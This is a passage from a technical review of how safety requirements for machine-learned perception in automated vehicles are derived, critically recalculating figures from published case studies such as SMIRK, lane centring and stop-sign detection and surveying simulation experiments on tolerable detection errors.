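Even for the published tracker, counting misses in any order, rather than only consecutive ones, greatly raises the bound. The tracker can lose the stopped car only if the detector misses it nine times in a row, which would happen in about one approach in 185 million if misses were independent. The published bound of one in 10,000 is about 18,000 times as high.

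Counting only runs of consecutive misses would tighten the bound, but the tighter bound would depend entirely on the assumption that misses are independent, which is least credible for long runs. Counting misses in any order leaves a margin that absorbs some clustering, though how much is unknown. Salay and colleagues count misses in any order because some sequences of non-consecutive misses are also hazardous, and they don't calculate the resulting margin.

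A tracker that keeps a missing car for nine frames may also keep a false detection for nine frames, which at this frame rate could mean braking for almost a second for something that isn't there. The worked case covers only missed cars, so a longer memory always looks better in the table. A developer would have to choose the memory length together with a limit on false braking.

### What the case leaves open

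Salay and colleagues call the analysis partial. It covers one hazard, one detector and only missed detections. The case assumes that once the stopped car is detected, the detector does not place it in the next lane and the system does not mistake it for a moving car. Either error could also keep the approaching car from braking. The case also assumes that every other part of the vehicle works as designed. The residual for all other hazards has no value, so the top claim reads "2.2 × 10⁻⁷ plus an unspecified term" and cannot show that the detector is safe enough.

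They also concede that assuming independence is appropriate only for "typical" cars. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame, so they propose a separate formula for such cars. Unusual cars could easily account for most of the bound, since one persistently missed car in every 10,000 would double it.

They also name statistical confidence as a gap. The 99% bounds apply only to individual miss rates and to the shares of crowded and uncrowded scenes. Other inputs, such as the distance between intersections and the 14-miss threshold, are assumptions or analysis results with no stated confidence, so the final figure can't be given a confidence level.

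The JRC guidance warns that adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the failures that remain in a well-tested car tend to occur in rare conditions. ISCaP avoids counting any crash twice, but the accuracy of its sum depends on its list of conditions and their weights, and a list with a single entry, crowding, probably leaves out most of the rare ones. The guidance accepts splitting a criterion into parts that engineers can validate separately, provided that the system's architecture makes the individual failures independent to some degree and that harm follows only if they all occur together. Fourteen misses by one detector meet the second condition but not the first, because nothing in the architecture makes a miss in one frame independent of a miss in the next.

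*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* later applied the template to a camera-based detector in the same stopped-car scenario. The researchers sorted driving images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and excluded two groups in which the detector was unreliable. In the remaining eight, they estimated a rate of 0.23 hazardous misses per frame, including an allowance for sampling error.

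They then multiplied this rate by the 0.0022 for the scenario and obtained 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or 18 crashes an hour. They describe the car's nine frames of tracker memory and the five further misses, but use neither in the calculation. Converting a per-frame miss rate directly to a crash rate is correct only if the detector misses each affected car for the whole approach. If misses are independent, a rate of 0.23 produces 14 or more misses in about 40% of approaches, so including the omitted step would have raised the bound further. They leave the user to set the acceptable limit and ask a safety expert to review the difference between that limit and the calculated figure.

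## How published case studies justify their numbers

Almost every input to the stopped-car case is published, so a reader can recalculate the result and see which assumptions affect it most. Four other published cases also derive numbers for a learned component from a hazard. They cover pedestrians at a crossing, lane centring on a highway, SMIRK's emergency braking, and stop signs. Richard Hawkins of the University of York is an author of three of them and of AMLAS, the guidance that SMIRK's developers followed, so agreement between the cases is weak evidence that a number is right.

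### A pedestrian at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, wrote requirements for a self-driving car that must stop when someone is on a crossing. They attached no tolerable failure rate to this duty, so none of the numbers below it can come from one. The detector, which receives 30 images per second, has three numerical requirements:

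- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it.
- It must not miss any of them in more than one frame in five.
- It must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position.

Gauerhof and colleagues justify their figure of 50 metres as the distance a car needs to stop comfortably. They assume that braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h each second, and conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres. But at that rate the car would stop in three seconds. Its average speed would be 30 km/h, so it would travel only 25 metres.

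Gauerhof and colleagues state no reaction time. A 1.5-second delay before braking would account for exactly the unexplained 25 of their 50 metres. So would braking half as hard, or multiplying the three seconds by the initial speed without allowing for the car slowing down. If the 50 metres include a 1.5-second delay, the detector has up to 45 frames to confirm the pedestrian after the car passes the 50-metre mark. If braking takes the whole distance, the detector has no frames left by then and must gather all its evidence from farther away, where pedestrians look smaller. Gauerhof and colleagues write that the car must decide by 50 metres at the latest, which fits braking over the whole distance better.

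The case study gives two reasons for its limit of one miss in five frames. Computing power in the car is limited, so the detector may not find every object in every frame, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. This is a good argument for tolerating isolated misses, but it doesn't justify the specific limit of one in five, because a detector that missed every second frame would also never miss two in a row.

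The wording is also ambiguous. If the one-in-five limit is an average over a recording, all the misses could be consecutive, which would affect the next component. If it applies to every run of five successive frames, the rule is extremely strict because it allows no exceptions. A detector that missed 1% of frames at random would break the rule about once every 90 seconds of video with a pedestrian in view.

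Gauerhof and colleagues justify the 50 centimetres only by citing an assessment that this gives pedestrians a sufficient safety margin. The figure conflicts with another of their assumptions, that anyone within one metre of the crossing intends to cross. If a pedestrian is 80 centimetres from the crossing and the detector places them 1.3 metres away, the detector meets the position requirement, but the car may still drive on. Widening the one-metre zone to 1.5 metres would solve this.

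The three requirements do not cover needless stops, so a detector could make many false detections at the crossing and still meet all three.

Gauerhof and colleagues then assessed a trained detector on JAAD, a public set of driving videos. Most pedestrians in it are much closer than 50 metres, and the team had no software for checking the one-in-five rule. They instead reported a log-average miss rate, which is averaged over settings that produce more or fewer false positives. It was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 29% of frames, independently from frame to frame, it would break the rule in 45% of five-frame sequences.

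### Lane centring and a template for requirements

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the requirement that the probability of a car leaving its safe area must stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The car drives along a US highway at 31 metres per second (112 km/h). A trained network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates the car's distance from the lane centre, and a controller steers.

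They argue that conventional templates for requirements don't suit a learned component. A typical result is "when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output the detected lane positions", which does not limit how often the positions may be wrong. Their own template has eight slots around the word "shall":

[context] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criterion] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

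The context is part of the operational design domain, and the input number is the number of frames over which testers judge the metric. A completed requirement might read: "On a dry, sunny highway with visible markings, the error in the car's estimated sideways position shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, at 95% confidence."

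The template makes omissions easy to spot. SMIRK's target of 93% accuracy, for example, would leave the last three slots empty. The confidence slot needs more work, because Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as the share of time a condition must hold and as uncertainty about the requirement, and they leave the details to a later paper. They also apply the template only to the component and not to the trained model, whose final requirements, such as "accuracy shall not be less than 0.889", again specify no number of frames, failure probability or confidence.

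### From 10⁻⁸ per hour to 143 frames

Shahbeigi and colleagues allocate 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the 10⁻⁸ per hour to perception as a whole, and use 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the calculation for the lane detector. They took their approach to risk budgets from an earlier formal model of self-driving safety. They divided the rate using component failure data that Richter and colleagues published in 2023, but don't show the division.

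The 0.66 metres comes from a calculation of the safe area that the paper also doesn't show. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres on each side, which leaves 0.29 metres unexplained.

The tracker may extrapolate old lane markings for at most 0.94 seconds when it receives no new ones. This figure does follow from the published data. A car that accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared for half of that time, and slows its sideways motion at the same rate for the other half, moves

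3 × 0.94² ÷ 4 = 0.66 metres

Shahbeigi and colleagues do not show this sum, so the match could be a coincidence, but 3 metres per second squared is their stated maximum acceleration. They also treat 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. There is no obvious way to derive 143 from the published inputs.

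### Two accuracy figures from one model

Shahbeigi and colleagues accept that neighbouring images are alike and that errors therefore persist. In their model, a frame fails with probability p at first, and each further failure in a row is 1.05 times as likely as the one before. They give the result without the formula, but this one reproduces it:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The solution is p = 0.027, so the detector needs an accuracy of at least 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues set the requirement at 0.889 instead. They say that "in practice" they balanced the calculated value against safeguards elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation. The lower requirement allows about four times as many errors, and they don't show how much of the reduction each safeguard justifies.

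The calculated value is also flawed because, from the 76th frame on, the factors in the product are greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. The last one is more than 27. Capping every factor at 1 raises the acceptable p to 0.24. With that change, an accuracy of 0.76 would be enough, and requiring 0.889 would be cautious.

| Assumption about consecutive errors | Allowed errors per frame | Accuracy needed |
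|---|---|---|
| Independent | 86% | 0.14 |
| Each 1.04 times as likely as the last | 5.3% | 0.947 |
| Each 1.05 times as likely (published) | 2.7% | 0.973 |
| Each 1.06 times as likely | 1.4% | 0.986 |
| Each 1.05 times as likely, capped at 1 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Requirement as published | 11.1% | 0.889 |

All the calculated rows use the same risk budget. The growth factor almost entirely determines the result, and Shahbeigi and colleagues give no source for their value of 1.05. The budget hardly matters, since making it 1,000 times as large raises the allowed errors only from 2.7% to 2.8%. The derivation of the accuracy requirement starts from a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but a very different rate would have produced nearly the same accuracy.

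This insensitivity also makes a likely unit mistake easy to miss. The higher-level budgets are per hour, but the formula applies 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a single run of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs, so failures at that rate would add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 150 times the limit for the whole car. Correcting this would lower the allowed error rate only from 2.7% to 2.6%.

### Recall, precision and a squared error

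Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated the next two requirements, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995, from two limits. Errors of either kind may occur in at most 2.7% of frames, and the network may report that there is no marking, correctly or not, in at most 79.8% of frames.

The 79.8% limit treats the 94 frames as independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the preceding accuracy calculation assumed that errors persist. With the growth formula, the limit would be about 8%.

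The two limits alone do not determine recall and precision. Recall can fall to 0.882 if all the permitted errors are misses, and precision can fall to 0.866 if all are false positives. One combination that gives both published values is 2% misses, 0.1% false positives and no report in 79.8% of frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues write that they explored valid combinations, but they do not explain how they chose among them.

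The published requirements are also inconsistent. A detector that just meets the recall and precision requirements can make errors in up to 9.4% of frames, more than three times the 2.7% used to calculate those requirements. Its accuracy is still at least 0.906, so the accuracy requirement of 0.889 excludes no detector that meets the other two.

The last requirement limits the mean squared error of detected lane positions to 0.66 metres, but a squared error has to be in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error can be 0.81 metres, which is more than the sideways limit the requirement is meant to enforce. Limiting the typical error to 0.66 metres would require a mean squared error below 0.44 square metres. Even then, single errors could be much larger, because the limit would apply only to the average.

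Shahbeigi and colleagues provide a table that links every requirement to the paragraph justifying it. The links make the gaps easier to find, but a reader can't recalculate the numbers from them.

The case has a clear rule for persistent failures. If a particular input always makes the network fail, developers must remove the fault and cannot justify keeping it by citing a low failure probability. They must also repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure found in validation. This avoids treating persistent misses as random ones. However, if developers follow the rule literally, the process might never end, because intensive testing of perception keeps finding such inputs.

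### SMIRK's borrowed targets

SMIRK's developers openly adapted most of their targets from others' work. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they based the targets mainly on the crossing case, and a 2019 paper by Henriksson and colleagues inspired the limits on missed pedestrians and false positives. The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS. The table compares each target with the result of an independent test on simulated images that the developers had not used for training.

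| Target | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | AMLAS | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | Henriksson and colleagues | 3.2% |
| False positives in at most 0.1% of images | Henriksson and colleagues | 0.015% |
| At most one miss in five frames, in 99% of sequences | Crossing case, with the 99% added | 97.7% |
| Position within 50 cm | Crossing case | Largest error 12.8 cm |
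| At least 10 images per second | Effect on braking distance | Met in simulation |

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues give the 93% figure only as an example of what a performance requirement may look like, and cite the crossing case for it. But the paper they cite, by Gauerhof and colleagues, contains no accuracy requirement. SMIRK's developers therefore built it to meet a figure for which neither AMLAS nor the cited paper gives a calculation.

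The paper reports that the 93% requirement was validated empirically, first in a feasibility study and later in system tests. In all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, the component detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame, and the car avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. The detector hardly ever missed in these tests, so they can't show whether one that only just reached 93% would be safe.

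The testers also calculated accuracy in an unhelpful way. They divided the number of correctly detected pedestrians by the number of all images, but about 4% of the images showed only a cone, a cube or another simple shape, so a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%. It would have failed if more than 7% of the images had contained no pedestrian.

### A rule that lost its tracker

SMIRK's sequence rule repeats the crossing case's limit of one miss in five frames, but SMIRK processes ten images per second instead of 30, so five frames last half a second instead of a sixth of a second. Gauerhof and colleagues justified the rule on the grounds that the next component ignores changes that last one frame. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a process with no such component. The car brakes at full power if the detector finds a pedestrian in an image and the checks accept the detection.

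Adding the 99% was an improvement, because testers can measure compliance with a rule that tolerates some exceptions. But the requirement permits more than one miss in up to 1% of sequences, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. The complete component had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test but fails the requirement as written. The report still concludes that SMIRK meets the requirement. The 3% may be a mistake, since on the developers' own test data the component had more than one miss in only 0.24% of sequences, well within both limits.

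The false-positive target influenced the design more than any other target. The developers set the detector's confidence threshold to meet it on their development data. On the independent test data, the detector alone produced false positives in 0.21% of images, twice the limit. The component passed only because a second network rejects images that look unlike the training data. This network cut false positives to 0.015% of images, but increased the number of images with missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

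Across all distances, 92% of the additional misses were images of a single figure, a male construction worker. These misses make up less than 4% of his images, and SMIRK still meets its 7% limit. In operation, however, once the second network has rejected an object, the system ignores that object in all later images, so one wrong rejection can make it miss a pedestrian for the rest of the approach. This design resulted from a target that the developers took from elsewhere to prevent ghost braking. Its effect on safety depends on how many of the 616 scenarios with the construction worker would be affected, which the published image counts don't show.

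### Stop signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the car industry's guidance on artificial intelligence to the stop-sign example that Paterson and colleagues used. It sets the same target, detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and also doesn't state the tolerable number of missed signs on which that target is based.

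The 80 metres should follow from the car's maximum speed and its worst braking performance, but Hawkins gives neither. At the braking rate in the crossing case and with no reaction time, a car can stop within 80 metres from speeds up to 107 km/h. At the gentler rate of 2 metres per second squared in the stopped-car case, the limit is about 64 km/h.

The false-positive requirement is ambiguous, which shows why York's template is useful. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that it must report no stop sign in more than 99% of these frames. The sentence can also mean that false detections are acceptable in up to 99% of frames, or that only detections with a confidence score above 99% count as errors.

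The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a car that misplaces a sign might obey one meant for traffic leaving the motorway. This is a good reason to limit the error, but it doesn't explain why the limit is 1.2 metres.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, the same as in the earlier version. This threshold is too low. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, so a detector with perfect precision that never finds more than 90% of the signs can score 0.90. That detector would miss twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. A score of at least 0.95 is needed to rule this out.

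The score also tests position unevenly, because it measures overlap in the image rather than distance in metres. A stop sign is usually less than a metre wide, so a box 1.2 metres too far to one side doesn't overlap the sign and already counts as wrong. Errors in distance along the road are harder to avoid with a single camera, but the score doesn't measure them directly.

### Where the figures come from

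The table sorts the main figures by origin, though some have more than one. For example, SMIRK's developers took its four-second threshold from an earlier braking system and then checked it against braking distances.

| Figure | Case | Can a reader reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Derived from physics** | | |
| 50 m | Crossing | Only with an unstated delay or weaker braking |
| 0.66 m sideways | Lane centring | No, simple geometry gives 0.95 m |
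| 0.94 s of extrapolation | Lane centring | Yes |
| 80 m | Stop signs | No, speed and braking are missing |
| **Derived from a risk budget** | | |
| Accuracy 0.973 | Lane centring | Yes, with probabilities above 1 |
| No report in at most 79.8% of frames | Lane centring | Yes, if frames are independent |
| Recall 0.910, precision 0.995 | Lane centring | Only by choosing a suitable mix of errors |
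| 95% of frames | Stop signs | No, the budget is missing |
| **Taken from earlier work** | | |
| 93%, 7% and 0.1% | SMIRK | No calculation given |
| One miss in five frames, 50 cm | SMIRK | Traceable to the crossing case |
| Four seconds to collision | SMIRK | Partly, from braking distances |
| **Judged by experts** | | |
| One miss in five frames, 50 cm | Crossing | No |
| Growth factor 1.05, accuracy 0.889 | Lane centring | No |
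| 99% of sequences | SMIRK | No |
| 1.2 m, mean average precision 0.90 | Stop signs | No |

Distances and times mostly have a physical basis, even where the published calculation is wrong or incomplete. Error rates seldom have such a firm basis. Of the four teams, only the lane-centring team published a risk budget, and it replaced the accuracy calculated from that budget with a figure based on judgement.

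Ganesh Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* credits earlier work on pedestrian detection with explaining its choice of metrics and values. The crossing case does give a reason for every number, but most of those reasons would support a range of values equally well. By contrast, Pai calculates the limit for the aircraft sign detector from a budget, and others can repeat and correct that calculation.

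### First figures and later revisions

The case studies present these numbers as provisional. Hawkins and colleagues write in AMLAS that safety assessment is "not a mere top-down process", and that developers should feed what they learn about the model back into the analysis of the whole system. Hawkins describes the stop-sign case as a single pass through a process that normally repeats many times. If the detector fails in fog, for example, developers might renegotiate the requirement so that the car drives only in fog up to a certain density. Shahbeigi and colleagues, whose detector ignores marks shorter than 30 centimetres, likewise expect tests to refine that threshold.

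This defence is reasonable. A team needs some target before it can train or test a detector, and a poor first guess does little harm if later work corrects it. But the tests in these cases mostly check whether a detector meets its target, not whether the target is right. A team could pass every test for years without finding out whether 93% was the right figure.

AMLAS suggests validating requirements in simulation, which could correct the number. For SMIRK, this would mean making the simulated detector miss 7% of nearby pedestrians, with the misses scattered at random in some tests and grouped in long runs in others, and counting the collisions. None of the four cases reports such a test.

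## Experiments that measure how much error is tolerable

To check whether a figure such as 93% is right, engineers can make a simulated detector worse until the vehicle starts to crash. They replace the detector in a simulation of the whole system with a program that takes the true position of every object and adds errors of a chosen kind, size and frequency. They run many encounters at each setting and record which settings keep the failure rate below a limit. A small version of this method found the shortest dangerous interruption in tracking in the stopped-car case. Unlike a Markov chain, such a simulation doesn't require reducing the vehicle's motion to a short list of states.

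### Mapping the safe designs

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, applied the method to an aircraft that detects other aircraft by camera and climbs or descends to avoid them. They describe the detector with three numbers. One is the camera's horizontal field of view, and the other two, x₀ and y₀, define how the detection probability falls with the distance r in metres:

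P(detection) = y₀ × (1 − r ÷ x₀) for distances between 200 and 1,000 metres, and zero otherwise

For example, with y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000, the detector finds 75% of aircraft at 500 metres and 55% at 900 metres. The aim is to find every combination of the three numbers that keeps the probability of a near-collision below a limit.

The obvious method is to test every combination of values for the detector's characteristics. Katz and colleagues chose 21 values each for x₀ and y₀ and eight for the field of view, then simulated 10,000 encounters for each of the 3,528 combinations. This required about 35 million simulations for a detector with only three characteristics. They treated the results as correct and compared three faster methods against them.

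- A Gaussian process fits a smooth surface of failure probabilities to a few measured combinations, on the assumption that similar detectors fail at similar rates. It needs a fixed number of encounters for each combination it samples. With 100, the estimates were so noisy that the method left out many safe combinations, and with 5,000 it became slow.
- Threshold bandits take their name from slot machines. Each combination is a machine, each simulated encounter is one pull of its lever, and the program has to find all the machines that pay out often enough. It concentrates on combinations that look safe or that it has rarely tried, but a result for one combination tells it nothing about the neighbouring ones.
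- Smoothing bandits, the method that Katz and colleagues propose, also run one encounter at a time, but each result counts in part for similar combinations. Ten successes for one detector might count as six for a slightly different one. The program learns from the data how widely to share results, and shares less where the failure rate changes quickly.

Smoothing bandits found most of the safe combinations after 500 simulations on a simpler problem, keeping a pendulum upright using camera images. Testing every combination took 4.4 million simulations. On the aircraft problem, smoothing bandits were again the fastest of the three methods, and at least 95% of the combinations they accepted were safe.

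The result is a set of permitted detectors rather than a single target, so a designer can trade a wider field of view against a longer range. Developers can easily test a network against this set by measuring how often it detects aircraft at each distance and checking that the curve stays above a permitted line. Katz and colleagues drew such lines under the curves of two real networks. In 200 simulated encounters, detectors that performed at the level of the lines had more near-collisions than the networks themselves, as expected, since the lines understate how well the networks detect aircraft.

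But their limit is much looser than a real safety target. They call a detector safe if fewer than 30% of encounters end in a near-collision, and every encounter in their simulator would end in one if the aircraft did nothing. At that limit, threshold bandits can accept a combination with 95% confidence after eight encounters without a failure. At a limit of one in 100,000, the same rule needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure for each combination, or a billion for the whole grid. Sharing results between neighbouring combinations reduces that number, but nobody has shown that the method still works when failures are so rare.

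The detection probability in this model depends only on distance and field of view, so one miss doesn't make the next more likely. A detector that never detects 40% of aircraft fails in 40% of encounters, which exceeds even the 30% limit. Its detection probability at each distance can still match that of a detector whose misses are scattered across all aircraft, so checking against the permitted line doesn't distinguish the two.

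### Which misses cause collisions

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same kind of aircraft, uses a risk function to calculate the expected harm from making a particular error in a particular state, assuming that later errors follow an estimated pattern. A pass counts as more harmful the closer the two aircraft are in altitude. Because the estimated pattern may be wrong, engineers can replace the expected harm with the average over only the worst outcomes.

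The aircraft in this study climbs or descends at 8 metres per second, and a near-collision means coming within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, it takes more than six seconds to gain 50 metres of vertical separation, and in that time they approach each other by about 600 metres. Failing to detect the other aircraft at 300 metres therefore makes no difference in such an encounter, because it is already too late to gain enough separation. Missed detections do the most harm when there is just enough time left to avoid the collision.

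The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. For example, if a pendulum leans to the right and the network overestimates the lean, the controller still pushes it back. If the network underestimates the lean by the same amount, the estimated position may be upright, so the controller does nothing.

Corso and colleagues used the risk function in two ways during training. They added it to the training loss to penalise risky errors more than harmless ones, and they generated more training images of the states in which an error raises the risk most. They trained each network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator and tested it in 1,000 simulated encounters. Compared with ordinary training, the extra images alone reduced near-collisions by 33%, and both changes together reduced them by 37%. The change to the loss had only a slight effect by itself.

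Recall rose only from 38% to 39% and precision from 78% to 79%, both within the variation between training runs. A requirement on recall would not have distinguished between the networks, although one led to more than a third fewer near-collisions.

Training on images from typical encounters, without weighting by risk, might have produced part of the gain, but the study doesn't include that comparison. The images chosen by risk show aircraft with the same range of speeds and nearly head-on courses as the test encounters, whereas the ordinary network was trained on images of aircraft in random positions and orientations.

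The calculation also assumes that each error depends only on the present state, which Corso and colleagues name as a limitation. This assumption rules out trackers, because their output depends on what the detector reported earlier. A simple tracker can be included by adding its memory to the state. The grid for the aircraft has about 108,000 states, and adding a count of zero to nine consecutive misses would multiply that by ten. This seems manageable, since the original calculation took less than ten seconds. A tracker that also estimates speeds and positions would need a much larger grid.

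Developers could use a risk function to improve an error limit, though the function doesn't set the limit itself. They could weight each miss by its risk and limit the weighted total, which would have distinguished the two networks that recall could not.

### Sequences of errors in a car

*Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh, Hari and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2021) proposes finding, for each driving scenario, every sequence of errors that leaves the car at a safe distance from all other objects. The paper calls the boundary around these sequences the safe contour.

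A ten-second scenario with ten time steps per second and one object that the detector either reports or misses at each step has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences. To narrow the search, Singh and colleagues suggest leaving out impossible errors, such as a car in the sky, and objects that could never collide with the vehicle. They also suggest skipping sequences that should have the same effect as one already tested, and using a simple simulator that runs a ten-second scenario in a few milliseconds.

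The last step turns the contour into requirements that limit the error in the car's own position, lengthways and sideways, and set a radius in front, behind and to the side within which the car must detect objects. A radius is easy to test, but it doesn't specify how long a miss may last, which the sequences were meant to provide. Singh and colleagues accept that the requirements may need more parameters. They report no experiments, so it is unknown how large the radii would be or whether the search is practical.

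Perception error models take the opposite approach and imitate the errors of an existing detector. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) ran the open-source driving software Apollo on recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, and compared its output with the correct labels. They divided the car's surroundings into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and sorted objects by how much of them was visible. For each zone and level of visibility, they estimated how likely Apollo was to lose a detected object or find a missed one again, and the size of its errors in distance and angle. Where a zone contained little data, they relied more on neighbouring zones.

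They then connected these models to Apollo's driving software in a simulator and ran each of three scenarios 500 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or the other car.

| Sensors | Pedestrian steps into the road | Slow car ahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Laser scanner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, laser scanner and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

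The camera-based system detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two systems. It failed because it estimated the pedestrian's position so inaccurately that the driving software did not predict a collision. All three systems would have met a limit on missed pedestrians. Adding a slow car ahead of the pedestrian made the camera-based system safer, because the vehicle using it then drove more slowly.

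*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier study by the same group, suggested that long gaps were the main danger when there was a vehicle ahead. It also simulated a pedestrian crossing the road and found that frequent short losses were dangerous too. The pedestrian was detected in every frame, but the tracker kept losing the track and starting a new one. As the probability of a loss approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. A requirement that limits only the length of gaps would therefore protect a vehicle directly ahead but not a crossing pedestrian.

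In another scenario, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the car failed even with perfect information, so no requirement on the detector could have made it safe. Which errors are tolerable also depends on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that one planner may handle false positives well and misclassified objects badly, while another does the reverse. An update to the planner can therefore invalidate the requirements on a detector that hasn't changed, so the team has to rerun the experiments.

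### Errors that simulations leave out

The models that Piazzoni and colleagues learned from data produce no false positives, because they only alter objects that exist. The labels cover two frames per second, so gaps shorter than half a second do not show up. They also acknowledge that a model is valid only if the simulated car behaves as it would with the real detector, and that checking this for models learned from real recordings would require tests with a physical car. They suggest comparing the size and distribution of the errors as an easier but weaker check.

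Persistent misses are a more serious problem. Suppose a detector never sees one object in 100 and misses each of the others in 5% of frames, independently from frame to frame. If each object appears in 40 frames, then in a model of the kind that Piazzoni and colleagues use, 21% of misses are followed by another miss. The model then gives ten misses in a row, or five seconds without a detection, a probability of about one in 20 million. In reality this happens to one object in 100. The model reproduces the average miss rate but leaves out almost all the dangerous cases. Sorting objects by zone and visibility helps only if the objects the detector never sees have their own category.

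Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared more kinds of error, including the detection of objects that do not exist. Their simulated car had to find a gap and cross a street with five other vehicles travelling at up to 54 km/h. They ran 8,695 crossings without added errors and 9,661 with one of six kinds of error. About 1% of the crossings without added errors ended in a collision.

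| Added error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 times |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| Directions wrong by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

This ranking depends on the error sizes the experimenters chose. A two-second delay might well be worse than a missing vehicle. Each figure also averages over runs in which the error had a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so it doesn't show what rate of that error is tolerable.

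The error probability also means different things for the two types of error. For "permanent" errors, the program draws once per run, so at 50% about half of the runs have an error throughout and the rest have none. For "intermittent" errors, it draws again in every 14.5-millisecond cycle. At 50%, a vehicle then flickers in and out of view, but the chance that it stays missing for the next half second is about one in 17 billion. Real detectors mostly fail for a second or two, such as while a pedestrian passes in front of a dark wall, and neither setting reproduces that. To derive a requirement, engineers would need to vary how long errors last separately from how often they occur.

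Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, object that simulations can never cover every scenario, and they replace them with a calculation. In their model, gaps in detection begin and end at random, and noise affects the measurements in between. They derive a condition under which the car's average squared error, for example in its distance from the vehicle ahead, stays bounded. In the simplest case, with one quantity to control, it becomes

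a × λ < b × (μ − 2a)

Here the error grows at rate a during gaps and shrinks at rate b otherwise, while gaps begin at rate λ and end at rate μ. Suppose the error doubles every second during a gap, when the detector misses the vehicle, and halves every second otherwise. If gaps last 0.2 seconds on average, the detector may miss the vehicle up to 42% of the time. If they last 0.6 seconds on average, the limit falls to 14%. If they average more than 0.72 seconds, the condition fails no matter how rare they are, because the model allows an occasional gap to last very long.

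The calculation limits gap length and frequency together, which is the form a requirement must take. But a bound on average error is a much weaker guarantee than a low collision rate. If the typical error is 1 metre, the bound guarantees only that errors above 10 metres occur less than 1% of the time. The theory also assumes linear equations of motion, and Yan and colleagues demonstrate it only on adaptive cruise control. *CoPEM* (2022) extends perception error models to vehicles that share what they perceive.

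### What people can still recognise

Experiments with people can supply a target without a simulator or a planner. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image does not impair human recognition, it should not impair a network's either. About 2,000 people took part through an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car.

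Hu and colleagues altered the images in eight ways, selected using a checklist of hazards in computer vision. For each kind of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images and five judged each original, which made 80,000 answers. No one saw two versions of the same image. The researchers used a measure of image quality to rate the visible damage from 0 (none) to 1. They then looked for the amount of damage at which people's answers became significantly worse.

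| Change to the image | Damage before accuracy falls | Damage before answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 |

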